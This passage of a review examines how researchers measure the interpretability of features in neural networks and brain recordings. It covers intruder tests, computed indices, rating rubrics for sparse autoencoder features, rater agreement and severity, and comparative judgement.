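| hammer | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
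| saw | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |

If a patch of cortex responds with twice the animal value plus the tool value, its responses to the four words are 8, 6, 4 and 3. The sum and difference of the two features give the same predictions, with weights of 1.5 on the sum and 0.5 on the difference. A person would easily prefer the original animal and tool features. The top words for "animals" are "dog" and "horse", while the top words for the sum are "dog" and "hammer", which give a rater little basis for spotting an intruder. Sparse non-negative coding also disfavors the sum and difference, because it forbids the difference's negative values and penalizes the sum for being active for all four words.

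Real features from the two methods are not exact mixtures of each other, so their predictions should be similar but not identical. The scores could also have been similar because both methods were close to the noise ceiling. In either case, the prediction scores alone would not have shown that people found one set of features much easier to understand.

Prediction can also improve while interpretability stays about the same. A 2015 study by Fyshe and colleagues, listed in the review by Klindt and colleagues, modified the sparse method. The new version predicted phrases better, but people did about as well as before at finding intruders.

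The gain from sparse coding is sometimes smaller than in the 2012 study. For another set of word vectors, Klindt and colleagues report that it raised annotators' accuracy at finding intruders from 57% to 71%, and agreement between annotators from 70% to 77%. Agreement was higher than accuracy both times, so annotators must sometimes have agreed when they were wrong. Two annotators with an average accuracy of 71% can both be right on at most 71% of the items, so they counted as agreeing on at least another 6% although both were wrong. For the original vectors, this minimum is 13%.

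### A computed substitute for human judgement

These tests are slow and expensive to run on thousands of features because they need people. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) put the cost of one large study of image networks at $12,000. They replaced the people with a computed score, which they then applied to brain recordings.

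Their interpretability index is the average similarity across the ten possible pairs of the five images that activate a feature most strongly. If similarity is 1 for two images with the same label and 0 otherwise, five images of cats score 1. Three cats and two cars score 0.4, because four of the ten pairs match (three pairs of cats and one pair of cars).

Klindt and colleagues measured the similarity between images in three ways. One compares the images' labels, and the simplest compares their average colour. The main measure, LPIPS, runs two images through a trained image network and compares the activity at several layers, which is meant to approximate how similar the images look to a person.

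Klindt and colleagues tested whether LPIPS could stand in for people, using data from Zimmermann and colleagues. Participants in that study saw images that activate a neuron strongly and images that barely activate it, then chose which of two new images would also activate it strongly. Klindt and colleagues applied a simple rule to the same pairs, picking the new image most similar under LPIPS to any one of the nine strongly activating images. They counted the rule as correct if it picked the same image as the participant, whether or not the participant was right.

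The rule matched people's choices moderately well in the early layers of ResNet50, an image network, with an area under the curve (AUC) of up to 0.71. The AUC is the probability that the rule scores a random case where people chose one image higher than a random case where they chose the other, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The match was worse in later layers, where neurons respond to more abstract things, and two other networks showed the same pattern.

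This check gives the index useful but limited support. It tested the rule for choosing between two images, not the index itself, and it covered only single neurons because nobody had collected human choices for combinations of neurons. Klindt and colleagues also tested the rule on networks trained on a large collection of photographs, but computed the index for a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories.

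They compared the 256 neurons in an early layer of that network with directions found by several methods. The best directions came from K-means, an algorithm that sorts patterns of activity into a chosen number of clusters and uses the centre of each cluster as a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) scored higher than the single neurons but lower than K-means, with a best average of −0.0188 compared with −0.0159 for K-means. The units are arbitrary, so these numbers rank the methods but don't show whether a person would notice the difference.

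The index may favour K-means because a cluster's top images all have activity patterns close to the same centre, and therefore close to one another. In an early layer, images with similar activity will often look similar, which is what the index measures. An SAE feature could respond to a single property, such as a red patch in the top left corner, that appears in images with nothing else in common. It would score low on the index even if a person could name the property immediately.

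Klindt and colleagues partly addressed the worry that the strongest images are unrepresentative. They repeated the two-image test with images from the middle of the activation range, using only the rule to make the choices. The rule's accuracy fell for both neurons and clusters, but remained higher for clusters. The clusters' advantage was largest when the rule used colour and smallest when it used labels.

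In a control experiment, clusters also scored higher than single neurons in an untrained network with random weights, so the gap doesn't show that the trained network has learned meaningful features and spread them over many neurons. Training did change the features, though. In the untrained network, an image's colour was a better predictor than its label of whether the image would activate a feature, but in the trained network the label was better.

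### The same score on brain recordings

Klindt and colleagues then applied K-means and the image-choice rule to three existing sets of recordings:

| Source | Recorded units | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of object vision | 449 sites | 447 faces and 932 other objects |
| A face-selective patch in the same region | 159 neurons | 2,100 greyscale human and monkey faces |
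| Visual cortex of eight people, by fMRI | Voxels (small cubes of brain tissue) in more than 16 areas | 9,000 to 10,000 per person |

Clusters scored higher than single units in all three. The 449 sites, which researchers had studied for their responses to faces, also had clusters for keyboard keys, round objects and written characters. Klindt and colleagues report the fMRI comparison for one of the eight people, and clusters scored higher in every area. The gain in colour tended to be larger in early visual areas, while the gain in labels tended to be larger in later ones.

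No person rated any of these brain features. Each score came from a rule whose agreement with people had been checked only on artificial neurons, where it was moderate in early layers and weaker in later ones. The two sets of macaque recordings come from a late stage of vision, so they probably resemble the layers where the rule agreed least with people. There is also no untrained brain to compare with, so it is hard to tell how much of the advantage would appear in almost any network that processes images.

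The 159 face neurons allow a check that does not depend on whether images look alike. The study that first published those recordings compared the neurons with β-variational autoencoders, networks that learn to split images into independent factors without being told what the factors are, and concluded that each neuron encodes a separate factor of the face images. Klindt and colleagues repeated the comparison with 400 of these networks and found that the clusters tended to match the factors better than the neurons did. Neurons and clusters that closely tracked a single factor also scored higher on the image-choice test. This suggests that the score measures more than superficial resemblance, although a person would not necessarily recognise a factor found by a network.

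In the fMRI data, clusters also matched better than voxels between people and between scanning sessions. This may partly be because a cluster combines many voxels, and averaging removes some of the random variation in each. A cluster's response should therefore be more repeatable than a voxel's, even if people can't interpret it.

### Asking people to name and place objects

Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, looked for the main dimensions along which people compare objects. These dimensions are the counterpart of features, but they come from people's choices instead of recorded activity.

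Participants saw pictures of three objects and clicked on the odd one out. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* explains that the instructions did not define what counted as odd, so participants decided what mattered. The 1,854 objects form about 1.06 billion possible sets of three. According to *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the study, Hebart and colleagues collected 1.46 million responses from around 5,000 people, covering 0.14% of the sets.

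They trained a small network to predict these choices by giving each object values on 90 dimensions, with a constraint that pushed most values to zero. As a simplified example, suppose there are only two dimensions, "food" and "round", and a carrot has the values (2, 0), a tangerine (2, 2) and a ball (0, 3). If the similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their values, it is 4 for the carrot and the tangerine, 6 for the tangerine and the ball, and 0 for the carrot and the ball. The tangerine and the ball are the most similar pair, so the model predicts that people will pick the carrot as the odd one out. If most people pick the ball instead, training raises the values for food or lowers those for roundness.

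The study found 49 dimensions, and people tended to label them consistently. People also rated objects along the dimensions. These ratings can be wrong, unlike scores for how much sense a feature makes, because the model has already assigned each object a value from the odd-one-out choices. Hebart and colleagues report that people could rate the objects accurately, and that the dimensions alone were enough to estimate how similar two objects would seem.

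This is strong evidence that people understood the dimensions and did not just think of a word for each. But the dimensions came from human judgements. If people choose the odd one out partly by asking which objects are food, we would expect them to recognise a food dimension later. Features of a neural network or a brain do not come from such judgements, so success with these dimensions is little evidence of how well people would do with an SAE.

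Later studies have used the same approach for other kinds of pictures. *Core dimensions of human material perception* (2025) derived 36 dimensions from more than 1.8 million judgements of 600 photographs of materials, including dimensions for "green" and "repetitive". In *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions*, participants named each dimension from videos arranged on a seven-level scale, from very typical to not typical at all, with up to three videos at each level. This let them check a name against weaker examples as well as the strongest ones.

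### Rating images instead of features

In *A Highly Selective Response to Food in Human Visual Cortex*, Khosla, Ratan Murty and Kanwisher (2022) analyzed the same fMRI recordings of eight people as Klindt and colleagues, and were surprised by one feature they found. They broke the recordings down into components, which are features that each contribute to many voxels. Their method allowed no negative values and used no information about what was in the images. It found about 20 components per person, and they concentrated on the five most consistent across people.

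The researchers looked at the 25 images that activated each component most strongly in each person. Four of the components seemed to respond to scenes, faces, text and bodies, all of which earlier studies had linked to this part of the brain. The fifth seemed to respond to food, which nobody had reported there before.

A polysemantic feature can look coherent when people judge it from 25 images. Khosla and colleagues therefore had participants in a separate experiment rate how salient food and each of the other four categories were in the 515 images that all eight people had seen in the scanner. They compared the ratings with the component's measured response to the same images, including the many that barely activated it.

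The raters judged the images rather than the component, so they could have agreed perfectly on which pictures showed food even if the component had nothing to do with food. In that case, the correlation would have been close to zero. Agreement among the raters makes the ratings more precise, but it cannot make them correlate with the brain data.

Images of food also tend to have warm colours, curved shapes and rich textures, so the component might respond to those instead. Khosla and colleagues used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things go together once the influence of others has been removed. With a single confounding property it is

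$$r_{fc\cdot v} = \frac{r_{fc} - r_{fv}\,r_{cv}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{fv}^2)(1-r_{cv}^2)}}$$

where $f$ is the food rating, $c$ is the component's response and $v$ is the visual property. Suppose the ratings and the response have a correlation of 0.6, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with warm colour. The partial correlation is (0.6 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 0.47, so colour explains only a small part of the match. If warm colour instead had a correlation of 0.8 with the ratings and 0.75 with the response, the numerator would be 0.6 − 0.6, and nothing would be left for food to explain.

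In the real data, the response still had a correlation of 0.58 with food salience after controlling for all the measured visual properties. The square of 0.58 is about 0.34, so food salience accounts for roughly a third of the remaining variation. The rest could be noise or something that the label "food" leaves out. After controlling for food, the response still had a correlation of 0.16 with a measure of how typical a colour is of objects rather than backgrounds. This measure is higher for warm colours.

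The ratings also let us compare features with single units. Across the eight people, food ratings had an average correlation of 0.53 with the component and 0.41 with the voxels that contributed most to it. Khosla and colleagues suggest that earlier studies missed the response to food because voxels mix it with other responses. For faces, the component and its top voxels matched the ratings equally well. So separating mixed signals can make a feature clearer to people, but single voxels are sometimes clear enough already.

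Several controls support the label. In each person, the component responded more to food than to other objects even when the pictures were so similar that a late layer of an image network responded to them almost identically. It also responded more to food in cool colours than to other things in warm colours. Khosla and colleagues then trained a model to predict the component's response and ran it on 1.2 million new photographs. The 1,000 photographs with the highest predicted responses all contained food, though this test used predicted rather than measured brain responses.

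They also registered their hypotheses after analysing four of the people, then confirmed them on the other four. They found a similar component in a separate dataset. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023) also reported two food-selective regions in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*. Their main analysis used the same eight people, so it is not an independent replication, but they added a test with greyscale pictures.

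All of this evidence could also fit a different label. *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* (2024) argues that these responses to food occur because people pick it up and use it, not because it is food. It notes that the studies based on the eight people did not report a response to tools, although the images include scissors and kitchen utensils. Khosla and colleagues had noted that responses to tools may lie mostly on the side of the brain, outside the area they searched.

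The salience ratings cannot settle this, because the raters judged only the categories the researchers thought of. If people find apples and sandwiches both edible and graspable, either account predicts a high correlation with "food". It would help to have people rate how graspable the objects in the same 515 images are, especially where the two labels disagree, as with a bowl of soup or a pair of scissors.

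## Rating features on a scale or rubric

In the food study, people rated photographs, and the researchers could compare the ratings with measured brain responses. Studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) more often use direct rating, in which a person looks at a feature's page of examples and scores the feature itself. This score can't be compared with a correct answer, so the obvious check is to have someone else score the same feature. None of the four best-known studies, from 2023 and 2024, reports how different people's scores for the same feature compare.

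### One scorer and a 14-point rubric

In the 2023 study by Bricken and colleagues, one of the authors, Adam Jermyn, scored a random set of features and neurons blind. Jermyn and another author, Nick Turner, had written the rubric. It begins with an open-ended task, which is to form an interpretation of the feature from its activations across the whole range and from the tokens it promotes. The rater then gives points for five things:

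| What the rater judges | Points |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the interpretation | 0–3 |
| How well the most strongly activating tokens fit it | 0–5 |
| How well the promoted tokens fit it | 0–3 |
| If some promoted tokens don't fit, whether a gap in strength separates them from those that do | 0–1 |
| How specific the interpretation is | 0–3 |

These add up to 15, but the maximum score is 14 because a feature whose promoted tokens all fit cannot get the extra point for a gap.

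Jermyn scored 412 activation intervals (slices of the activation range) from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where a 0 meant that Jermyn could not form a hypothesis about the neuron. Bricken and colleagues considered features scoring above 8 "quite interpretable", but described this threshold as very subjective.

Generous scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since a generous rater who couldn't tell features from neurons would have scored both higher. The blinding may have been imperfect, though, because an expert might sometimes have guessed which was which from the examples. The researchers also left out 168 of the dictionary's 4,096 features because they were never active on 100 million examples, and another 292 because they were active on fewer than one in a million. The median of 12 therefore describes the other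 89%.

Features with the same total score can have different problems. A score of 12 could mean full marks for everything except specificity (3 + 5 + 3 + 1), as with a vague interpretation that fits everything. It could also mean a specific interpretation that fits the activating tokens perfectly but the promoted tokens badly (3 + 5 + 1 + 3). A feature could score 11 with no points for its promoted tokens, so a score above 8 doesn't show that the feature affects the output as its interpretation suggests.

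A score of 0 from a single rater is also ambiguous, because the feature may have no pattern or the rater may have missed it. Every later item in the rubric depends on the rater's interpretation, so a rater who misses the pattern gives 0 to a feature that a more observant rater might give 12.

Scoring intervals separately showed that those with stronger activations fitted the interpretations better than those with weaker ones, a pattern that one score per feature would have hidden. Bricken and colleagues suggest that some learned features may point in slightly the wrong direction, which would make them inconsistent when only weakly active. But the 412 scores are not independent, because Jermyn judged all of a feature's intervals against the same interpretation. An error in that interpretation would affect all of the feature's scores.

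One early reader complained that the description of the scoring was "fairly vague". The reader accepted that the features were much more interpretable than neurons, but was unsure how useful the interpretations were in absolute terms. The complaint seems partly fair. The appendix lists the rubric's items and their ranges but doesn't describe what separates, for example, a confidence of 2 from a confidence of 3, so another laboratory could use the same form and apply a different standard. Nobody else scored these intervals, so agreement between raters can't be calculated.

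### Yes, maybe or no

In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced the "Gated" SAE, which determines whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. It reconstructed activations more accurately than an ordinary SAE with the same number of active features, and the researchers wanted to know whether its features were still as interpretable.

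Five people rated features from the language model Pythia-2.8B, and seven rated features from the language model Gemma-7B. They saw the features in random order and did not know which SAE or layer each came from. Because of a technical problem, raters saw one group of Gemma features separately. For each feature, raters decided whether some explanation accounted for its behaviour, especially on its strongest examples. They wrote down any explanation they found and answered Yes, Maybe or No to whether the feature was interpretable.

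Only one person rated each feature, since there were as many ratings as features. On Pythia, each of the five raters rated one Gated and one ordinary feature from each of 15 places in the network, for 150 ratings of 150 features. On Gemma, six raters rated one feature of each kind from each of 12 places, and a seventh rated two of each kind from each place, for 192 ratings of 192 features. This design efficiently compares two kinds of SAE, but it can't measure agreement between raters.

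Rajamanoharan and colleagues counted No as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2. They paired each Gated feature with an ordinary one from the same place, scored by the same rater, and took the difference between the two scores. Suppose a severe rater gives an ordinary feature 0 and a Gated one 1, while a lenient rater gives 1 and 2. The raw scores for the two kinds overlap, but both differences are 1, because subtracting cancels out how severe each rater is.

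The average difference was 0.13 in favour of Gated SAEs, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Over 171 pairs, that is a net gain of about 22 points, equivalent to moving 11 features from No to Yes. If Gated features were no more interpretable than ordinary ones, a result at least this favourable would occur about 6% of the time (p = .060). The p-values for Pythia and Gemma separately were .15 and .13.

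They concluded that Gated features were at least comparable, but that they could not be certain Gated features were better. That seems right, because the interval makes it unlikely that Gated features are much worse and is consistent with a modest advantage or none. Pairing also could not remove all the noise, since the two features in a pair are otherwise unrelated. A difference of 1 might reflect the SAEs, the particular features drawn or the rater's mood.

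A follow-up paper, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024), compared Gated SAEs with TopK and JumpReLU SAEs. A TopK SAE keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input. A JumpReLU SAE sets an activation to zero if it is below a threshold learned for that feature. The comparison used 81 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 9B, covering the three kinds at three layers, three sites within each layer and three levels of sparsity. Five raters each scored one feature from every SAE, for 405 ratings.

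All three kinds received similar ratings. With 135 ratings for each, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points for a share near 50% and about 12 for the difference between two such shares, so the study could have missed a real difference of ten points. It gives good evidence against a large loss of interpretability, which was the main worry, but weak evidence that the three kinds are equal.

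The raters could also answer Yes, Maybe or No, but they saw examples from the full activation range and judged whether the feature was "mostly monosemantic", meaning that it responded mainly to one kind of thing. For the imaginary feature that fires strongly on cats and weakly on invoices, a rater concentrating on the strongest examples, as in the Gated study, could reasonably answer Yes, while a rater in this study should probably answer No. The two studies' shares of Yes answers are therefore not comparable.

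Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not report whether two people ever rated the same feature. Each SAE had about 131,000 features, so if raters received features at random, two raters would very rarely have seen the same one.

### Scores from 0 to 100

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used a much finer scale in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Their main aim was to find circuits, small sets of features that together produce a particular behaviour. They ranked the features of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, for a task by estimating how much changing each feature's activation would change the output.

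Raters saw the tokens that most activated a feature, the tokens whose probabilities changed most when the researchers removed the feature, and a series of shaded passages. They wrote a description and gave the feature two scores from 0 to 100, one for interpretability and one for how complex its meaning was. The average interpretability scores were:

| How the researchers chose the units | Neurons | SAE features |
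|---|---|---|
| At random | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| The 30 with most influence on matching a verb to its subject | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| The 30 with most influence on classifying people's professions from short biographies | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Choosing influential neurons barely changed neuron scores, but choosing influential features raised feature scores by about 10 points in one task and 29 in the other. Influence on the output alone doesn't seem to make a unit interpretable. The score of 81.5 is far from typical, since it comes from 30 features chosen for one task, and random features averaged almost 30 points less.

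The raters may account for part of the gap between the two tasks. Marks and colleagues noticed that people often labelled features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. Matching a verb to its subject depends on grammar, so features for that task may have looked less coherent than they were.

They call the raters "crowdworkers" but recruited them from the Slack channel of ARENA, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. They expected that a random sample of people would have given more varied ratings. They do not report how many people took part or whether any two scored the same feature, so there is again no measure of agreement.

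Averages on such a fine scale are hard to interpret. An average of 52.8 could mean that nearly every feature was half clear, or that half scored about 95 and the other half about 10. The second case would be much better for someone hoping to use the features, because half of them would be almost fully understandable.

### Studies since 2025

More recent studies have more often used several raters, though mostly to check an automated method. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o, a language model, to score features for interpretability from 1 to 5 and sort them into low-level, high-level and undiscernible. The paper compared GPT-4o's answers with people's for 100 features. GPT-4o and the people put nearly identical shares of features in each category, and most of their interpretability scores differed by less than 2 points.

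Both results are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Two raters who each call half of the features low-level produce identical shares even if they disagree about every feature. If two raters chose whole numbers from 1 to 5 at random, there would still be a 52% chance that their ratings differed by less than 2 (13 of the 25 possible combinations). The results also compare people with a language model, not with each other.

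*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared three methods of generating images that show what a feature in an image network responds to. The raters, four people and two AI models, saw four images from each method for each of 100 random features, without knowing which method had made them. They described what the images had in common and scored them from 1 to 4 using a shared rubric.

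In this design, several raters describe the same feature. To measure how similar their descriptions are, the study uses a network to convert each one into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then calculates how widely the lists vary. One method had both the highest scores and the most similar descriptions. But descriptions from raters who gave high scores get more weight, so the measure mostly captures whether the raters who saw a pattern saw the same one. If three raters wrote "striped fabric" with a score of 4 and a fourth wrote "unclear" with a score of 1, the fourth description would have little effect on the result.

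The clearest case of two people scoring the same features is in *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper presents an automated system that describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes and how the two are connected. For example, a feature might respond to mentions of cats and promote affectionate words such as "cute". Two researchers experienced with SAEs rated the system's descriptions of this connection for 40 features, without seeing each other's scores or the system's own.

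The researchers' ratings were mainly meant to check a language model that scored the same descriptions from 1 to 5 and passed those with at least 4. The model's verdicts on which descriptions were good enough matched one researcher's for 38 of the 40 features (95%) and the other's for 37 (92.5%). On a pass-or-fail question, the two researchers can differ only where one of them differs from the model, which happened for at most 2 + 3 = 5 features, so they must have agreed on at least 35.

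Even such high agreement is weak evidence of how well raters would agree using Bricken and colleagues' rubric. The two researchers judged an interpretation that had already been written, so neither could score a feature badly because they failed to think of one. Two raters starting from the examples alone would probably agree less often.

### What the numbers on a scale mean

One way to make ratings more comparable, drawn from psychometrics (the study of psychological measurement), is to anchor the scale by attaching a description or an example to each number. Suppose a rater sees ten passages and looks for the single description that fits the most passages. An anchored scale could give 1 if it fits at most three passages, 2 if it fits four to six, 3 if it fits seven or eight, and 4 if it fits nine or ten. If two raters then give a feature 2 and 4, they can compare the passages they counted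 and find where they differ. This would be much harder with a scale that only ran from "not interpretable" to "very interpretable".

Anchors like these need further rules. "Written in English" might fit all ten passages, so the rubric should also require descriptions to exclude most other text. "Cats or invoices" might fit all ten too, so raters need a rule on whether to allow an "or". Writing the anchors forces researchers to choose which property to measure, which may be as useful as the extra agreement.

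The number of categories matters too. If there are only three, most features may get the same rating, even when some are clearly better than others. The 101 categories in the study by Marks and colleagues let raters record small differences, but extra categories help only if people can distinguish them, and raters probably can't reliably tell a 62 from a 65.

To average verbal answers, researchers must also assume how many points each answer is worth. Suppose raters give one SAE five Yes answers and five No answers, and give another ten Maybes. If No counts as 0, Maybe as 1 and Yes as 2, both SAEs average 1. If raters use Maybe to mean "probably not" and it should count as 0.5, the second SAE averages 0.5. The JumpReLU study avoided this problem by reporting the share of each answer instead of an average.

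### One impression behind several scores

A rubric with several parts may give less information than the number of scores suggests, because a rater who likes a feature may give it high marks on every part, including parts that deserve lower ones. Psychologists call this a halo effect. It also works in reverse, when one puzzling passage makes everything else about a feature seem worse.

Bricken and colleagues' rubric looks vulnerable to one overall impression influencing every sub-score, because the same person forms the interpretation, states how confident they are in it and then judges how well the evidence fits. Suppose each of the four main sub-scores has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the error in the total has a standard deviation of 2 points. If one overall impression causes all four errors, they are identical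 and don't cancel, so the standard deviation is 4 points, twice what we would calculate by assuming independence.

Sub-scores may rise and fall together because of a halo effect, or because features with coherent inputs really do tend to promote coherent outputs. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have two people score the same features. Suppose one rater's scores for activating tokens correlate at 0.8 with their own scores for promoted tokens, but at only 0.5 with the other rater's scores for promoted tokens. One person's overall impression can't explain the 0.5, but it probably explains the extra 0.3. A simpler precaution is to have different people judge the activating tokens and the promoted tokens, using the same written interpretation.

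### Severe and lenient raters

Some people give lower scores than others for the same evidence. Suppose two raters score four features:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient rater | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Severe rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The two raters never give the same score, yet they rank the features identically. Their disagreement doesn't affect which feature comes out best, but it does affect how many features score at least 4, which is two for the lenient rater and one for the severe rater. It matters most when each feature has only one rater. If the severe rater happened to score mainly features from one SAE, that SAE would look worse just because of who rated it. The Gated and JumpReLU studies avoided this by having every rater score features of every kind.

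Differences in rater severity lower reliability most when the features are similar in quality. Suppose each score comes from a randomly chosen rater, the raters' severity has a standard deviation of 1 point, and nothing else adds error. If the features' quality has a standard deviation of 2 points, the variances are 4 and 1, so the reliability of a single score is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If the features' quality has a standard deviation of only 0.5 points, the variances are 0.25 and 1, and the reliability falls to 20%, even though the raters' severity varies no more than before.

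A common correction is to subtract each rater's average. In the table, this turns both rows into −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the disagreement disappears. The correction works if every rater scores the same features or a random share of them. If one rater gets mostly good features and averages 4, while another gets mostly bad ones and averages 2, the correction erases a real difference between the features. One solution is to have all raters score a few of the same features, which shows how harshly each person scores and lets researchers measure agreement.

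### Comparing features instead of scoring them

Another way to deal with severity is comparative judgement, in which a rater sees two features and picks the more interpretable one instead of scoring each. The severe and lenient raters in the table would make the same choice for every pair.

Researchers can turn many such choices into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each feature a positive strength $s$ and assumes that people choose feature A over feature B with probability

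$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}$$

Suppose people compare three features, with 30 choices for each pair. They choose A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and A over C 24 times. The best-fitting strengths make each feature's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C do this. A's expected wins are 30 × 4/6 = 20 against B and 30 × 4/5 = 24 against C, which add up to its actual total of 44. The same calculation gives 30 wins for B and 16 for C, which also match their actual totals.

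The model also predicts that if A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A should beat C by four to one, or 24 times in 30. If people had chosen A over C only 15 times, no set of strengths would fit all three results well. They might have judged one pair by how specific the features were and another by how well the promoted tokens fitted. An average of scores from 1 to 5 could easily hide such a change of standard.

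The main drawback of comparative judgement is that only the ratios between strengths matter. Strengths of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same probabilities as 4, 2 and 1, so the same results could come from three excellent features or three poor ones. Comparative judgement alone could therefore show that SAE features are more interpretable than neurons, but not that they are interpretable enough to be useful. Including a few reference items would help, such as a feature that researchers understand well and a set of unrelated passages. A feature that people choose no more often than the unrelated passages probably has no pattern they can see.

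Comparisons also take a lot of work. The 162 features and neurons in the 2023 study would form 13,041 pairs. Fitting the model doesn't require all of them, as long as a chain of comparisons connects every feature to every other, but raters must still read two pages of examples for each choice. Also, a feature that wins every comparison has no finite best-fitting strength.

In best-worst scaling, the rater sees a set of, for instance, four features and picks the most and the least interpretable. If these are A and D, the rater has ranked A above the other three and D below B and C, which settles five of the six pairs with two choices. The simplest score for a feature is the number of times raters picked it as best, minus the number of times they picked it as worst, divided by the number of times it appeared. A feature that appears in eight sets and is picked as best in five and worst in one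 scores (5 − 1)/8, or 0.5. The score depends on the other features in those sets, so a mediocre feature would do well if it appeared mostly beside polysemantic neurons. Drawing the sets at random makes this less likely.

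## Tasks with a correct answer

A direct rating records what someone thinks of a feature, even if it takes the form of a comparison. But researchers can compute a feature's activation on any input, so they can also ask questions that have correct answers. For example, a rater might study some passages that activate a feature and then say which of two new passages also activates it, and researchers can check the answer against the actual activations. A rater who confidently misreads a feature might give it full marks on a rubric, but will get many answers wrong in a performance task like this.

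### Spotting the intruder

The test that Murphy and colleagues used on word features, in which people look for a word that doesn't belong, comes from research on topic models. A topic model finds themes, called topics, in a collection of documents without being given a list of them. Each topic is a set of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and each document is a mixture of topics. Researchers usually judged these models by how well they predicted the words of unseen documents, and assumed that the topics would make sense to people. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009) tested that assumption in *Reading Tea Leaves*.

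"Reading Tea Leaves: How Humans Interpret Topic Models" (2009) describes a test that adds an intruder to a topic's five most probable words. The intruder had a low probability in that topic but a high probability in another, because a word that was rare in every topic might have stood out just for being unusual. Eight paid online workers saw the six words in random order and picked the one that didn't belong. If the words are dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people pick "apple" at once. If they are car, teacher, platypus, agile, blue and Zaire, people have to guess. A topic's score is the share of people who pick the intruder.

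One topic's top words were "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers picked "taxis", which was wrong because the model had put it among the topic's five most probable words. The topic would look very clear if we scored it by how well the workers agreed, but it gets at most 1 out of 8 when scored against the answer key.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to newspaper and encyclopedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, was usually the best at predicting unseen documents, but people did worst on its topics. Across all the fitted models, people tended to score lower on topics from models that predicted better.

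The correlated model's largest gain in prediction over latent Dirichlet allocation, the most common kind of topic model, was only about 4% more probability for a typical word. The topics may also have been more coherent than their scores suggest. As Chang and colleagues point out, the intruder for one topic may have come from a closely related one. A word from a theatre topic is harder to spot among words about painting than a word from a tax topic, even though the painting topic is equally coherent in both cases.

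In a second task, people saw the title and opening sentences of a document and four topics, each shown as eight words. Three were the topics the model weighted most heavily in that document, and people had to find the fourth. For a neural network, this would be like asking which features are active on a given input, instead of which inputs activate a given feature.

Worse mistakes get lower scores. The score is the natural logarithm of the intruder's weight in the document divided by the weight of the topic the person picked. Suppose a document is 50% economics, 30% sport, 15% law and 1% cookery, with cookery as the intruder. Picking cookery scores 0, picking law scores ln(0.01/0.15), or −2.7, and picking economics scores ln(0.01/0.50), or −3.9. People did well on an article about the Lindy Hop, a dance, and badly on one called "Book", which touched on history, science and commerce.

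### From words to passages

Paulo and Belrose adapted the intruder task to SAE features. They used whole passages instead of single words because many features are active on several tokens in a passage. Their SAEs came from four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model. For each question, they:

1. ranked the texts that activate a feature by how strongly they activate it, and divided them into ten equal groups, or deciles;
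2. picked a decile at random and drew four texts from it, each 32 tokens long;
3. added a text that activates other features but not this one;
4. highlighted the tokens on which the feature was active in the four texts, and about as many random tokens in the intruder;
5. asked the rater which of the five was the intruder.

People were right 65% of the time across 56 features, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy averaged 78% for the deciles with the strongest activations. It was over 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

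The raters were Paulo and Belrose themselves. Because the questions had correct answers, they couldn't simply be generous, but they had built the task and knew SAE features well, so other people might have scored lower. They also saw 10 to 20 questions about each feature on average, and could have applied what they learned from one question to the next. To reduce this effect, they shuffled the features so that questions about the same one rarely came in a row.

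### Choosing between two images

For image networks, the usual task is the choice between two images that Klindt and colleagues tried to automate. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* to test synthetic images, a popular way of explaining units. A computer adjusts these images step by step until they activate a unit as strongly as possible. Nobody had measured whether they helped people predict what a unit would do.

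Participants saw reference images that activate a unit of Inception v1 very strongly or very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with ordinary photographs. With no reference images, participants did little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the two new photographs alone were not enough to identify the answer.

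A follow-up experiment with 23 people found no significant difference between lay participants and those who already knew about such networks. An experiment this small could miss a moderate difference, so the result is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't matter. Showing participants fewer images had a clearer effect. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 65% for synthetic images.

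These scores are close to the best that people could achieve. Borowski and colleagues wanted an upper limit on how helpful the images could be, so they took the two new photographs from the extremes of the unit's activations. The result shows that people can tell what a unit responds to most from what it responds to least.

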